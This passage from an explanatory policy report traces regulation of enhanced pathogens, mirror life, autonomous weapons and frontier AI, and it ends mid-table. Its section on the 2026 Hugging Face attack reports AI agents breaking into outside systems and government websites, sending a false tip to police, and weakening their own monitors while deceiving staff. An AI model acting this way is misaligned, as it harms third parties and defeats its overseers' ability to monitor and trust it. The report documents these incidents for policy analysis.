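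Some scientists who support tighter regulation share this worry about vague wording, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports that other specialists object to the ban itself, arguing that limits on carefully regulated research could leave the country less prepared for future outbreaks. A narrower definition would satisfy these specialists but bring back the complaint of 2023. The policy also requires the White House to reconsider the text at least every four years, so another rewrite is likely even if nobody demands one.

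### The warning about mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Living things use almost entirely left-handed amino acids to build proteins and right-handed sugars in their DNA. Chemists can make the opposite forms, and some are promising as drugs because the body's enzymes do not fit them and so break them down slowly. A mirror organism would consist entirely of these reversed molecules, and the first would most plausibly be a bacterium.

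On 12 December 2024, 38 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, called for a halt to efforts to create mirror organisms, as HuffPost Greece's *«Mirror Life»* reports. They published an article in *Science* and a 299-page technical report. According to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, several of them had considered mirror organisms a long-term goal until their own analysis changed their minds. They thought the first such organism was at least a decade away and would need large investments.

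The scientists argue that people, animals and plants might all respond weakly to a mirror bacterium, because immune systems detect bacteria partly by the shape of their molecules. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also fail to attack it. A mirror bacterium would find fewer nutrients it could use, but the scientists concluded that a sufficiently robust one might still thrive outside the laboratory. John Glass, who helped make the first cell with a synthetic genome, is quoted in Hindustan Times' *‘Mirror life’* as saying that once somebody has built one mirror cell, many more kinds would be comparatively easy to engineer.

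Nobody has tested any of this on a whole mirror organism, because none exists. The Russian-language news site kz24.news reports in *Опасность зеркальной жизни* that British government science advisers have noted that reversed molecules might help a bacterium evade immunity but also hinder some of the ways bacteria infect cells. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China, whose group makes mirror-image enzymes, has argued that fears about organisms that remain far off should not stop research on the molecules. The signatories also want to keep the useful molecules. The harder disagreement is over intermediate steps, such as mirror versions of the machinery that cells use to make proteins. This machinery could make drugs more cheaply, but it would also bring a mirror cell closer.

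### Commitments and rules since the warning

The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, which funds basic science, has said it will not support attempts to create mirror organisms. This position matters because research in this field depends on funders. The US National Science Foundation gave two grants linked to mirror life in 2019.

In July 2026, nineteen months after the warning, American officials wrote the researchers' distinction between organisms and molecules into the funding rules. A footnote to the new policy adds the "creation of mirror organisms" to the banned outcomes. Officials could have banned an earlier step, such as building the protein-making machinery, but they named only the finished organism. The ban also excludes purely computational design unless a listed foreign entity takes part.

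Three days after the policy became public, Parker, Crawford and colleagues wrote in *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (2026) that governments had not yet set out policy responses. One footnote is weak evidence against this. In 2025 Glass called for laws to prevent anyone from building mirror life, but no national statute or treaty appears to do so. The UN secretary-general's scientific advisers issued a non-binding warning in 2026.

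Their colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, also published a strategy in July. RAND argues that governments must act before the first mirror organism exists, because containment might become impossible once the first experiment succeeds, according to Homeland Security Newswire's summary, *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*. Adjusting rules as evidence comes in, as is usually advised, would offer little protection. RAND also rejects secrecy, which Szilard favoured in 1939, because the materials and skills are spread around the world. It recommends openness and early talks with China.

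### Restraint before and after the results

By the time officials took up the influenza papers, the researchers had results, trained staff and careers to defend. Their main funder believed in the work and also helped to judge its risks. Congress had abolished the Atomic Energy Commission for a similar combination of roles. These circumstances probably explain why the government first chose review and temporary pauses. The researchers may still have been right about the benefits, and the 2026 ban shows that being established does not always protect a field.

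The mirror life scientists gave up much less by agreeing to early restraint, because nobody had a mirror organism to study or sell, and chemists could keep working on mirror molecules. Their restraint has not been tested, since nobody can yet make a mirror organism. The pressure to abandon it will come if a laboratory gets close after years of funded work on the intermediate steps.

Collingridge's dilemma also fits mirror life imperfectly, because the scientists believed they already knew enough about the harms from ordinary biology. If they are right, waiting for better evidence would mean waiting for an irreversible accident, whereas forgoing the research by mistake would mean losing a line of work that hardly anyone was pursuing.

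| Event | Enhanced pathogens | Mirror life |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | September 2011 | Not reached |
| First binding rule | March 2012 | July 2026 (United States funding only) |
| Settlement | None after 15 years | None |

This timeline starts in September 2011, when Fouchier described his results at a conference in Malta. It could instead start in 2001, when Australian researchers reported that they had accidentally made a mouse virus more deadly. The first binding rule would then come 11 years after the start. With either start date, the rules have not settled, because the government replaced its main policy as recently as July 2026.

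The ban on creating mirror organisms is a footnote to that policy. A future administration that rewrites the rules on enhanced pathogens could drop the ban by accident, which is a good reason for Congress to put it in a separate law.

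## Autonomous weapons and the talks in Geneva

Once a person switches it on, an autonomous weapon finds and attacks targets without anyone approving each attack. Diplomats have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. By November 2026 the treaty's 128 members had agreed on a description of autonomous weapons, but not on whether the rules for them should be binding.

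### A gun that waits and a drone that searches

The Phalanx gun has defended American warships since 1980, and hardly anyone wants to ban it. Its radar detects an incoming missile, a computer determines whether it is a threat, and in automatic mode the gun fires without a human order. The crew may have only seconds to react to a missile flying low over the sea. They decide when to use automatic mode, and the gun can only hit targets close to the ship.

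The Harpy, an Israeli drone from the 1990s, hunts for enemy radar. Its operators send it to an area, where it can circle for hours until it picks up the right kind of signal and dives at the source. The operators do not choose the particular radar, and they may not know who is near it when the drone strikes.

Both weapons select their own targets, so a definition based on that ability includes both. They differ in how long they run unsupervised, how large an area they cover, and how much their operators know about what is in that area.

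In December 2025 the expert body in the talks, the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS), was working from a broad definition. Its *Rolling text* (2025) describes a weapon that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks, even if a person set the parameters of the target beforehand. Read literally, this includes the Phalanx in automatic mode. The definition could be so broad because the draft did not ban the whole class. It prohibited, for example, any use whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law of war requires.

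According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, one objection to the word "lethal" in September 2025 was that death is an effect of using a weapon, not a characteristic of it. The chair kept the word but added that a weapon can still meet the definition even if someone can use it without killing.

### From informal meetings to agreed elements

Members of the convention held informal meetings from 2014 to 2016 and then set up the expert group, which first met in November 2017. In 2019 they endorsed eleven guiding principles, which affirm that international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war, applies fully to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for what the weapons do. The principles are soft law, and most governments could accept them without changing anything.

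In 2023 the members told the group to write the elements of an "instrument", without deciding whether it would be a treaty. The group then met formally for 30 days over three years, as its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, told a preparatory meeting in September 2026. The UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* is an automatic transcript of that meeting.

Supporters of a treaty also went to the United Nations General Assembly in New York, which decides by majority vote but cannot bind governments on such matters. The Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, by 152 votes to 4. In October 2026, 163 states in one of its committees backed a text calling for negotiations.

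The expert group adopted its elements by consensus on 4 September 2026. They include a description of the weapons, a requirement for control and human judgment, and measures to reduce risk. The American delegate said the group had long been unable to agree on a description. The Austrian delegate complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. Turkey joined the consensus but told the closing session, according to the UN transcript, that the references to control and human judgment created no new legal standard.

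### What governments want

About 100 countries want a binding treaty, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. Austria argues that without a treaty, each government will interpret the law in its own way. Others say existing law leaves a gap in accountability, because it places duties on states and people, and machines cannot have duties. ThePrint reports this from In den Bosch.

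The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, made the most detailed case. In August its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations but asked for two additions. The first would ban autonomous weapons that target people, because a machine may not recognise that a soldier is wounded or surrendering. The second would limit the weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A civilian bus that carries troops in the morning may be a lawful target then, but it may be carrying only civilians when the weapon strikes. An earlier draft contained a similar restriction on targets.

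The ICRC's proposal is much less sweeping than the phrase "a ban on killer robots" suggests. The targets it would allow include missiles and military radars, so the Phalanx and the Harpy would be largely unaffected.

A second approach is a political declaration, in which governments promise good conduct but accept no legal duty. The United States launched one on military AI in 2023, and more than 50 governments endorsed it. At the September meeting, the US delegate asked for more time to work out how existing law applies and for governments to exchange information on their own practices, because both the technology and those practices are changing quickly. France and Switzerland hold intermediate positions. France wants to ban some systems and regulate others, and Switzerland would accept a mix of binding and political commitments.

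Russia sees no convincing case for restrictions beyond existing law, says the weapons can reduce harm to civilians, and wants each state to decide what form human control should take. India worries that an international instrument might stigmatise the technology or impede legitimate research, and points out that countries face different threats. China supports further rules in principle. Since 2018 it has favoured a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but it defines them so narrowly that few weapons in development would qualify.

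These reasons closely match military interests. Countries that expect to build the weapons consider existing law adequate, while many that expect only to face them disagree. Either argument could still be right, but the pattern suggests that another year of legal analysis would change few governments' positions.

### The November 2026 conference and the consensus rule

The members began their Seventh Review Conference on 16 November 2026. The conference could have authorised negotiations on a treaty, as seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed. Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the cancellation of some formal meetings. Delegates later argued overnight about a few words and finished after 4 a.m. on Saturday 21 November.

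They gave the expert group two years to "elaborate" an instrument and to recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

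The mandate is a small advance because the group must now produce an instrument rather than just elements of one. But the mandate postpones the question that divided governments in 2023.

Under the convention's consensus rule, any one of the 128 members can block a decision, so support for a treaty can grow for years without affecting the timetable. In September 2025, 42 states said jointly that the draft was ready for negotiations. By the following August, more than 70 states, 66 of them members of the convention, had said they were ready to negotiate, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026). Russia's objection was still enough to prevent a decision to negotiate. The rule also lets a government remove a paragraph it dislikes by refusing to agree to the rest of the text.

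Some members are looking for ways around the consensus rule. Panama has suggested using Article 8 of the convention, which lets a majority call a conference on a new protocol. That conference would probably still need consensus to adopt one. Other members might take the talks outside the convention altogether. In 1996, after talks under the convention had produced only modest limits on landmines, Canada invited willing governments to write a ban elsewhere, and they signed one 14 months later. The United States, Russia and China have never joined that treaty, and in 2025 five European members that border Russia began to leave it.

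South Africa and South Korea both argued in September for keeping the talks under the convention, where the major military powers take part. The main choice about timing seems to be whether to keep the consensus rule. Without it, countries could agree on a treaty within a couple of years, but the treaty would probably not bind the main producers.

### Weapons in use during the talks

In March 2021 a UN panel reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had attacked retreating fighters in Libya the year before. The panel described the drones as programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, but it did not establish that any drone had chosen a target on its own.

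The war in Ukraine has since given armies a strong reason to automate, because jamming cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot. Some drones now use AI for the "last mile", when software takes over part of identifying the target and steering towards it after launch, according to *Crucea Roșie avertizează că armele autonome dezvoltate cu AI ar putea scăpa*, an article on the Romanian news site Playtech that draws on The Guardian. A drone whose pilot has already picked out a particular tank arguably falls outside the Geneva description, because it has not selected the target itself, but it falls inside if the software chooses among several vehicles. An enemy who finds the wreckage may be unable to tell whether the pilot or the software chose the target.

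Playtech also mentions Israel's use of AI in Gaza to generate lists of possible targets. This software is not an autonomous weapon if a person decides on each strike, though an officer who approves long lists quickly may not exercise much judgment.

Activists say armies have used drones able to strike independently in a few cases but not yet on a large scale, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). This claim is hard to check because a video of a strike does not show who or what chose the target.

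Battlefield use could push governments towards a treaty by making the harm visible. The use of gas in the First World War preceded the ban of 1925, and injuries to civilians helped to win the ban on landmines. But battlefield use also gives armies a weapon that a ban would take away. Members of the same convention banned blinding lasers by consensus in 1995, before any army depended on them. Cordula Droege, the ICRC's legal chief, warns that limits will become much harder to set if governments wait.

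The use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine probably makes a broad treaty less likely, because the governments whose consent matters most are learning that autonomy helps weapons work despite jamming. A narrower ban on weapons that target people may have better prospects, since much of the military value lies in destroying vehicles, radars and other drones. But Ukraine and Russia also use drones against individual soldiers every day, and as the software improves, even the narrower ban may soon become harder to agree on.

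### Choices that may last

In November 2012 the US Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09, one of the first national policies on autonomous weapons. It defines them as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The Geneva description is very similar. Diplomats had other options, since British military doctrine at the time used "autonomous" only for systems that could understand a commander's higher-level intent, which no weapon could do. The American definition therefore plausibly shaped the international one, although the ICRC and others used similar wording during the talks.

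The directive allows autonomous weapons but requires designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve certain systems before development and again before use. The department revised the directive in January 2023 but kept this approach.

The rival test, "meaningful human control", came from Article 36, a British campaign group, in 2013. It spread quickly because supporters did not have to settle what "meaningful" required. The elements adopted in September 2026 require both control and human judgment, so each side can say that its own term was included. Turkey's statement shows that a government may think it has conceded very little.

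In 2013 governments took the subject to the 1980 convention, a choice that may have a longer-lasting effect than either phrase. It gave every member a veto and limited the talks to armed conflict. The ICRC raises the possibility in its working paper that police forces could buy the same weapons, and a protocol to this convention might not stop them.

Researchers have had less influence on the technology itself. In 2015 thousands of them signed an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. After staff protested against a Pentagon contract, Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped the promise in February 2025. Joseph Redmon, who created a popular free program for recognising objects in images, gave up such research in 2020, partly because of its military uses, but other programmers released a new version of the program within months. Cheap cameras,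 small computers and free software are available almost everywhere, so governments have no obvious point at which to restrict supply.

### At least 46 years without settlement

The start date used here is 1980, when the Phalanx entered service and showed that a gun could select and fire at targets by itself. Readers who think the Phalanx, as a ship's last defence, is too different from the weapons now in dispute could instead start from 2021, the year of the Libya report.

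| Event | Date | Years from the Phalanx (1980) | Years from the Libya report (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First binding national rule: US directive | November 2012 | 32 | 8 before |
| First binding international rule specific to these weapons | None by November 2026 | At least 46 | At least 5 |
| Settlement | None by November 2026 | At least 46 | At least 5 |

The directive counts as a binding rule because the Defense Department pays for its weapons and can refuse to approve them, but the department can rewrite the directive without asking Congress.

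Both intervals will grow. The expert group has until 2028 to finish its text, and a new protocol doesn't take effect until six months after 20 countries have accepted it. If the group uses all its time, no binding rule under the convention can take effect before 2029.

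## Frontier AI, from research practice to the first laws

A large language model learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. During training, its developers adjust billions of numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights and enough computers can run the model. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, is the best-known product built on such a model. Newer systems can also work as agents, carrying out long tasks on a computer with little supervision.

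Governments have agreed on binding rules for frontier AI sooner than for autonomous weapons, and AI companies supplied much of the content of these rules. Between 2019 and 2023, developers measured progress by the amount of computation used, argued over whether to publish model weights, wrote their own safety frameworks and began testing models for dangerous abilities before release. Each practice is now in a law or an official agreement, though sometimes in a form that no longer suits the technology.

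### Operations as a legal measure

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a model's errors fall smoothly and predictably as developers add weights, text and computation. This gave companies a good reason to spend money on larger models, and researchers began to describe models by the computation used to train them.

The unit is a single arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication. A common estimate for a training run is six operations for each weight and each token (a word or fragment of a word) of training text. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion weights and read about 300 billion tokens:

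6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.15 × 10^23 operations

In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required companies to share safety test results with the government and to report on any model trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations", about 300 times the total used to train GPT-3. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, according to CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster. Eight months later California still used the order's wording for the compute threshold in SB 53, its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act.

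The European Union set its threshold ten times lower. Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then assess and reduce "systemic risks".

Counting computation is practical because a company knows roughly how much a training run will use before it starts, so a duty can apply before anyone knows what the model can do. Lawmakers could have used revenue, the number of users or test scores instead, and an annex to the EU Act lists some of these as further grounds for designating a model. Computation therefore meets the earlier test for a category that lawmakers took from researchers.

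### What a training threshold misses

Since late 2024 developers have improved their models' answers by letting them work for longer before replying. Running a model takes about two operations per weight for each token it writes, so a model with 100 billion weights uses about 10^14 operations to write a 500-token answer. If it first writes a million tokens of working, trying approaches and correcting mistakes, the answer takes 2,000 times as much computation and may solve a problem that the quick answer got wrong. A hundred million such answers would use 2 × 10^25 operations, twice the European threshold. None of this computation would count toward the threshold, because the laws measure the computation used to train or modify a model, not to run it.

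Training has also become more efficient. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 37 billion weights for each token. By the formula above, that took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the European threshold. A month later the company released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. R1 came close to OpenAI's best public model on several tests.

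If computing gets cheaper, more developers can afford to train models above a fixed compute threshold, so the law covers more of them. But the law covers fewer capable models if engineers need fewer operations to reach the same ability. If both happen, the threshold can cover too many developers and still miss some capable models.

*Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a 2026 student note in the *Washington University Law Review*, examines another weakness in California's first attempt, SB 1047. The bill applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. In 2024 the two thresholds covered roughly the same models. But the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, had projected that the cost of a 10^26-operation training run would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029. A model could then be well above the operations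 threshold and still be exempt because it cost less than $100 million to train. The bill let a state agency change the operations threshold from 2027, but not the cost threshold.

An early version of SB 1047 also covered any model likely to perform as well as one above the threshold. Legislators removed that clause by the summer of 2024, after pressure from technology companies. In September Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, warning that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. The deleted clause would have addressed at least part of his objection.

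Later lawmakers kept the computation threshold but tried to make it less rigid. In Europe, the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model poses none. The Commission can also change the number through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. The Act's preamble counts computation used to generate artificial training data, which matters because a small model can learn a great deal from a large one's answers. SB 53 counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and directs a state department to recommend updates to the definitions every year.

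The federal government went further in June 2026, when President Trump signed an order on pre-release access to powerful models. According to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*, officials decide whether a model is covered by testing its cyber abilities against a classified benchmark. This deals with both cheap training and long answers, because a test can measure what a model does regardless of how it came to do it. But officials can test a model only after it exists, and a company cannot know in advance what score will cause its model to be covered.

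| Measure | Which models or developers it covers | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Over 10^26 operations | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Presumption over 10^25, or designation | In force |
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Over 10^26 and over $100 million | Vetoed |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Over 10^26, with most duties only if revenue exceeds $500 million | In force |
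| Utah HB 286 (2026) | Over 10^26, with the heaviest duties from $500 million in revenue | Failed in the state senate |
| Federal order of June 2026 | Cyber ability, by a classified test | Voluntary |
| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | Over 10^26 | Sponsor rewriting it |

Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes the Utah bill, and the same outlet's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) gives the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. So American legislators were still copying a number from 2023 after the White House had stopped using it. They probably kept it because it is simple and companies already know whether they are above or below it.

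### Staged release and published weights

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but published only a small version, saying that people might use the full model to produce spam and false news. It released larger versions over the next nine months and the full one in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. With GPT-3 it stopped publishing weights and sold access over the internet, so it could refuse a customer or change the model later. Meta, by contrast, gave researchers the weights of its LLaMA model in February 2023. Someone leaked them within about a week, and that July Meta published a successor for anyone to download.

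Under the EU Act, developers who publish a model's weights under a free licence are exempt from most of the technical documentation that others must prepare for regulators and customers. They still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. The exemption ends if the Act classifies the model as posing systemic risk.

Laws that rely on a developer's continuing control are hard to apply to published weights, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied, as American officials had learned with encryption software. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and critics feared that this would discourage developers from publishing weights. A more recent federal proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would also require the "technical capability" to shut systems down, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities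 And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). For an open model, that duty would make sense only for whoever runs a copy. Attention may already be shifting toward those who run copies, since the law firm WilmerHale expects Congress to look more closely at companies that host Chinese open-weight models, in *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026).

Staged release has had a clearer influence. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and on 2 June it expanded access to about 200. The order Trump signed the same day sets out a similar sequence. A participating developer gives the government access for up to 30 days, then works with officials to choose "trusted partners", and only later releases the model to everyone.

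All these rules treat a model's release as the point when it becomes dangerous. This made sense for GPT-2, which could do nothing until somebody used it. But an agent can cause harm on other people's computers while its developer is still training or testing it, as several did in 2026. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring large developers to assess catastrophic risks from their own internal use of a model.

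### Company frameworks from Seoul to Sacramento

In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out levels of dangerous ability and the precautions each would require. Anthropic took the idea from the biosafety levels used in laboratories, whose history includes the rules that followed Asilomar. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published a similar document in May 2024.

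Days after Google DeepMind's document came out, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The commitments, which no court could enforce, were to publish frameworks defining the level at which risks became intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if the companies could not keep the risks below that level.

The EU's code of practice of July 2025 made the frameworks part of a legal system. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to write a framework, decide in advance what level of risk they will accept, and report serious incidents. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act's underlying duties are mandatory, and following the code is the easiest way to show compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused.

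California's SB 53 copied the practice more directly. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it defines and assesses thresholds for dangerous abilities. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework, which in 2024 would have risked only embarrassment.

SB 53 leaves most of a framework's content to the developer. It does not set the level of risk at which development must stop, and a developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version with its reasons within 30 days. A developer that promises little can comply more easily than one that promises a lot. The law also does not make the Seoul promise to stop if necessary a legal duty. Rabitz's account of rules that harden while their substance changes little fits this case well.

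Some legislators want the government to be able to intervene directly. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Anthropic circulated a narrower bill in October 2026. According to *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the Commerce Department would have to ask a court to block a model, and could do so only if the model posed an imminent and foreseeable danger of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing $1 billion in damage. The bill would also override parts of state law, including SB 53. Safety advocates criticised it as weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and Anthropic said it would reconsider the thresholds and change the clause on state laws.

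### Tests before release

Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI paid outside experts to look for dangerous behaviour, a practice known as red-teaming. That July, leading companies promised the White House they would test models internally and externally before release. The executive order of October 2023 required the largest developers to share their test results. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that gave the American AI Safety Institute access to new models before and after release.

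Under Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, developers of models with systemic risk must carry out evaluations, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing". In California, large developers must publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a frontier model, and state to what extent outside evaluators took part.

Federal policy has gone back and forth. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* argues that the June 2026 order has the same underlying logic as the earlier review, because both aim to let the government see powerful models before the public does. The main difference is that developers can now decline the review. An earlier draft would have given the government 90 days for it, but Trump cancelled the signing of that draft in May after pressure from technology executives. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI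 Executive Order*, notes that the final text rules out using the order to create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

It is hard to judge how well the arrangement works. In September a coalition of advocacy groups asked the President to publish the still-confidential framework behind the review (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

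The other weakness is that companies mostly test their own products. The note on SB 1047 warned that this could lead to superficial compliance. Recent laws address the problem with outside auditors. Illinois requires safety audits, and in September 2026 California passed two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, to certify independent evaluators and register AI auditors. Pre-release testing seems sound as a category, but a test can itself be dangerous when the model is an agent with access to other computers.

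### Response times after ChatGPT

Governments reacted to ChatGPT at very different speeds. One count of the days from its launch on 30 November 2022 gives these figures:

| Response | Days after launch |
|---|---|
| Italy's data protection authority blocks ChatGPT | About 120 |
| China's rules on generative AI take effect | About 258 |
| United States issues Executive Order 14110 | About 334 |
| EU negotiators agree on the AI Act | About 373 |

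Existing powers explain the speed, according to the source of the count. Italy used the EU's privacy law, in force since 2018. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law. Chinese officials built on their rules for recommendation algorithms and on their synthetic media rules, issued five days before ChatGPT appeared. The EU had been working on its Act since 2021. The table therefore shows how quickly officials could find a power to use, not how quickly a legislature can write a law from scratch.

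The measures also differ in kind. Italy lifted its block within a month, after OpenAI changed its privacy notices. China's rules cover services offered to the public and exempt research that stays inside a laboratory. Since 2023, services that could influence public opinion have had to pass a compulsory check before release, mostly for content, which includes a security assessment and algorithm registration. China has since added narrower rules, including some for human-like chatbots that took effect in July 2026.

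### The laws in December 2026

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 with duties based on how people use a system. A program that sorts job applications, for example, counts as high-risk. Adding a chapter on general-purpose models caused a dispute late in the negotiations. Verfassungsblog reports that industry lobbied to keep the models out of the Act altogether. Negotiators reached agreement in December 2023, and the Act entered into force in August 2024.

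The Act's bans on certain uses of AI applied first, from February 2025. The late chapter's duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. Most of the high-risk duties from the original proposal were due that same month, but the EU postponed them to December 2027 and, for AI built into regulated products, August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), a digest by the Turkish law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin, records that the EU recognised the first technical standard for meeting the high-risk duties only on 14 October 2026, so companies would have had none to follow in August.

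The United States has no comparable federal statute. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which also requires safety plans and incident reports, takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports. Virginia's governor has told a task force to ask AI companies for the same confidential reports they give to New York and the European AI Office, according to Blank Rome's *The BR Privacy, Security & AI Download* (2026).

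Congress has not decided whether these state laws will survive. The FRONTIER Act originally barred states from adding duties on audits, risk transparency and incident reporting. On 19 November its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, published an outline under which stricter state laws would stand. At a debate in early December, a trade group called for one national standard (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, objected to a proposal to block state laws for three years, a period he called "a lifetime in AI".

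At the federal level, companies have made promises instead. On 29 September 2026, the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists its four parts: technical controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The one-page accord says only one thing about legislation, that turning these steps into law may make sense "over time". Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor or testing method.

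International rules are even less binding. In September, 20 governments and the EU adopted *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, and China issued the third version of its AI safety framework, according to Buza and Yönt Gökcen (2026) in *Global Digital Policy Roundup*. That month the United States also announced a dialogue with China and a channel for discussing AI incidents. The two governments use different names for the talks. Axios reported the agreement in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) and said the next exchange is due by November. Neither the talks nor the channel imposes a duty on any developer.

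### After the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their cyber abilities. In August METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. Later disclosures showed that OpenAI's agents had also accessed American and Australian government websites without permission. In October Anthropic revealed that its agents had tried to apply for visas and had sent a false homicide tip to Philadelphia police. On 20 October OpenAI reported that agents doing internal coding work had weakened the systems that monitored them and deceived staff.

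Companies changed their own policies first. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down and promised outside evaluators access inside the company. OpenAI promised evaluators the same access. It paused training of its most capable models on 25 September and said three days later that it would not release the newest one. These are large concessions, but each company can reverse its own. They may also carry a legal risk, because four subscribers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies broke antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown.

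The federal response was mostly voluntary too. Besides the accord, three agencies published ten practices for handling incidents during training and testing, such as limiting agents' access to networks and keeping monitoring systems out of the agents' reach. A new Super Intelligence Force called on companies to disclose incidents immediately and is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities early in 2027. The Federal Trade Commission has been more forceful, ordering OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over documents about the incidents and demanding testimony from Anthropic executives. It used existing consumer protection law, as the Italian authority had used existing privacy law in 2023.

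Binding law has changed much less. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September. The clearest new statutes are two California laws on evaluators and auditors, which Newsom signed on 9 September. Legislators had introduced both in 2025, before the incidents, so the incidents may have helped the bills pass but did not prompt them. The conventions that followed Chernobyl also relied on existing text.

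The incidents have had more effect on bills that have not yet passed. SB 53 requires a developer to report a loss of control if it causes death or injury, and to report that a model deceived it if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Both rules could miss a break-in that hurts nobody. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the reworked FRONTIER Act would require reports of more kinds of incident, and audits where AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, partly because of concerns about AI. Their win improves the bill's chances, but Trump would still have to sign it or Congress would have to override his veto.

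### First rules in 2023 and no settlement

This section starts from May 2020, when OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 showed that one model could attempt many tasks it had not been specifically trained for. ChatGPT's release is the best alternative start date, since few people outside the field had noticed GPT-3.

| Event | Date | Time from GPT-3 (May 2020) | Time from ChatGPT (November 2022) |
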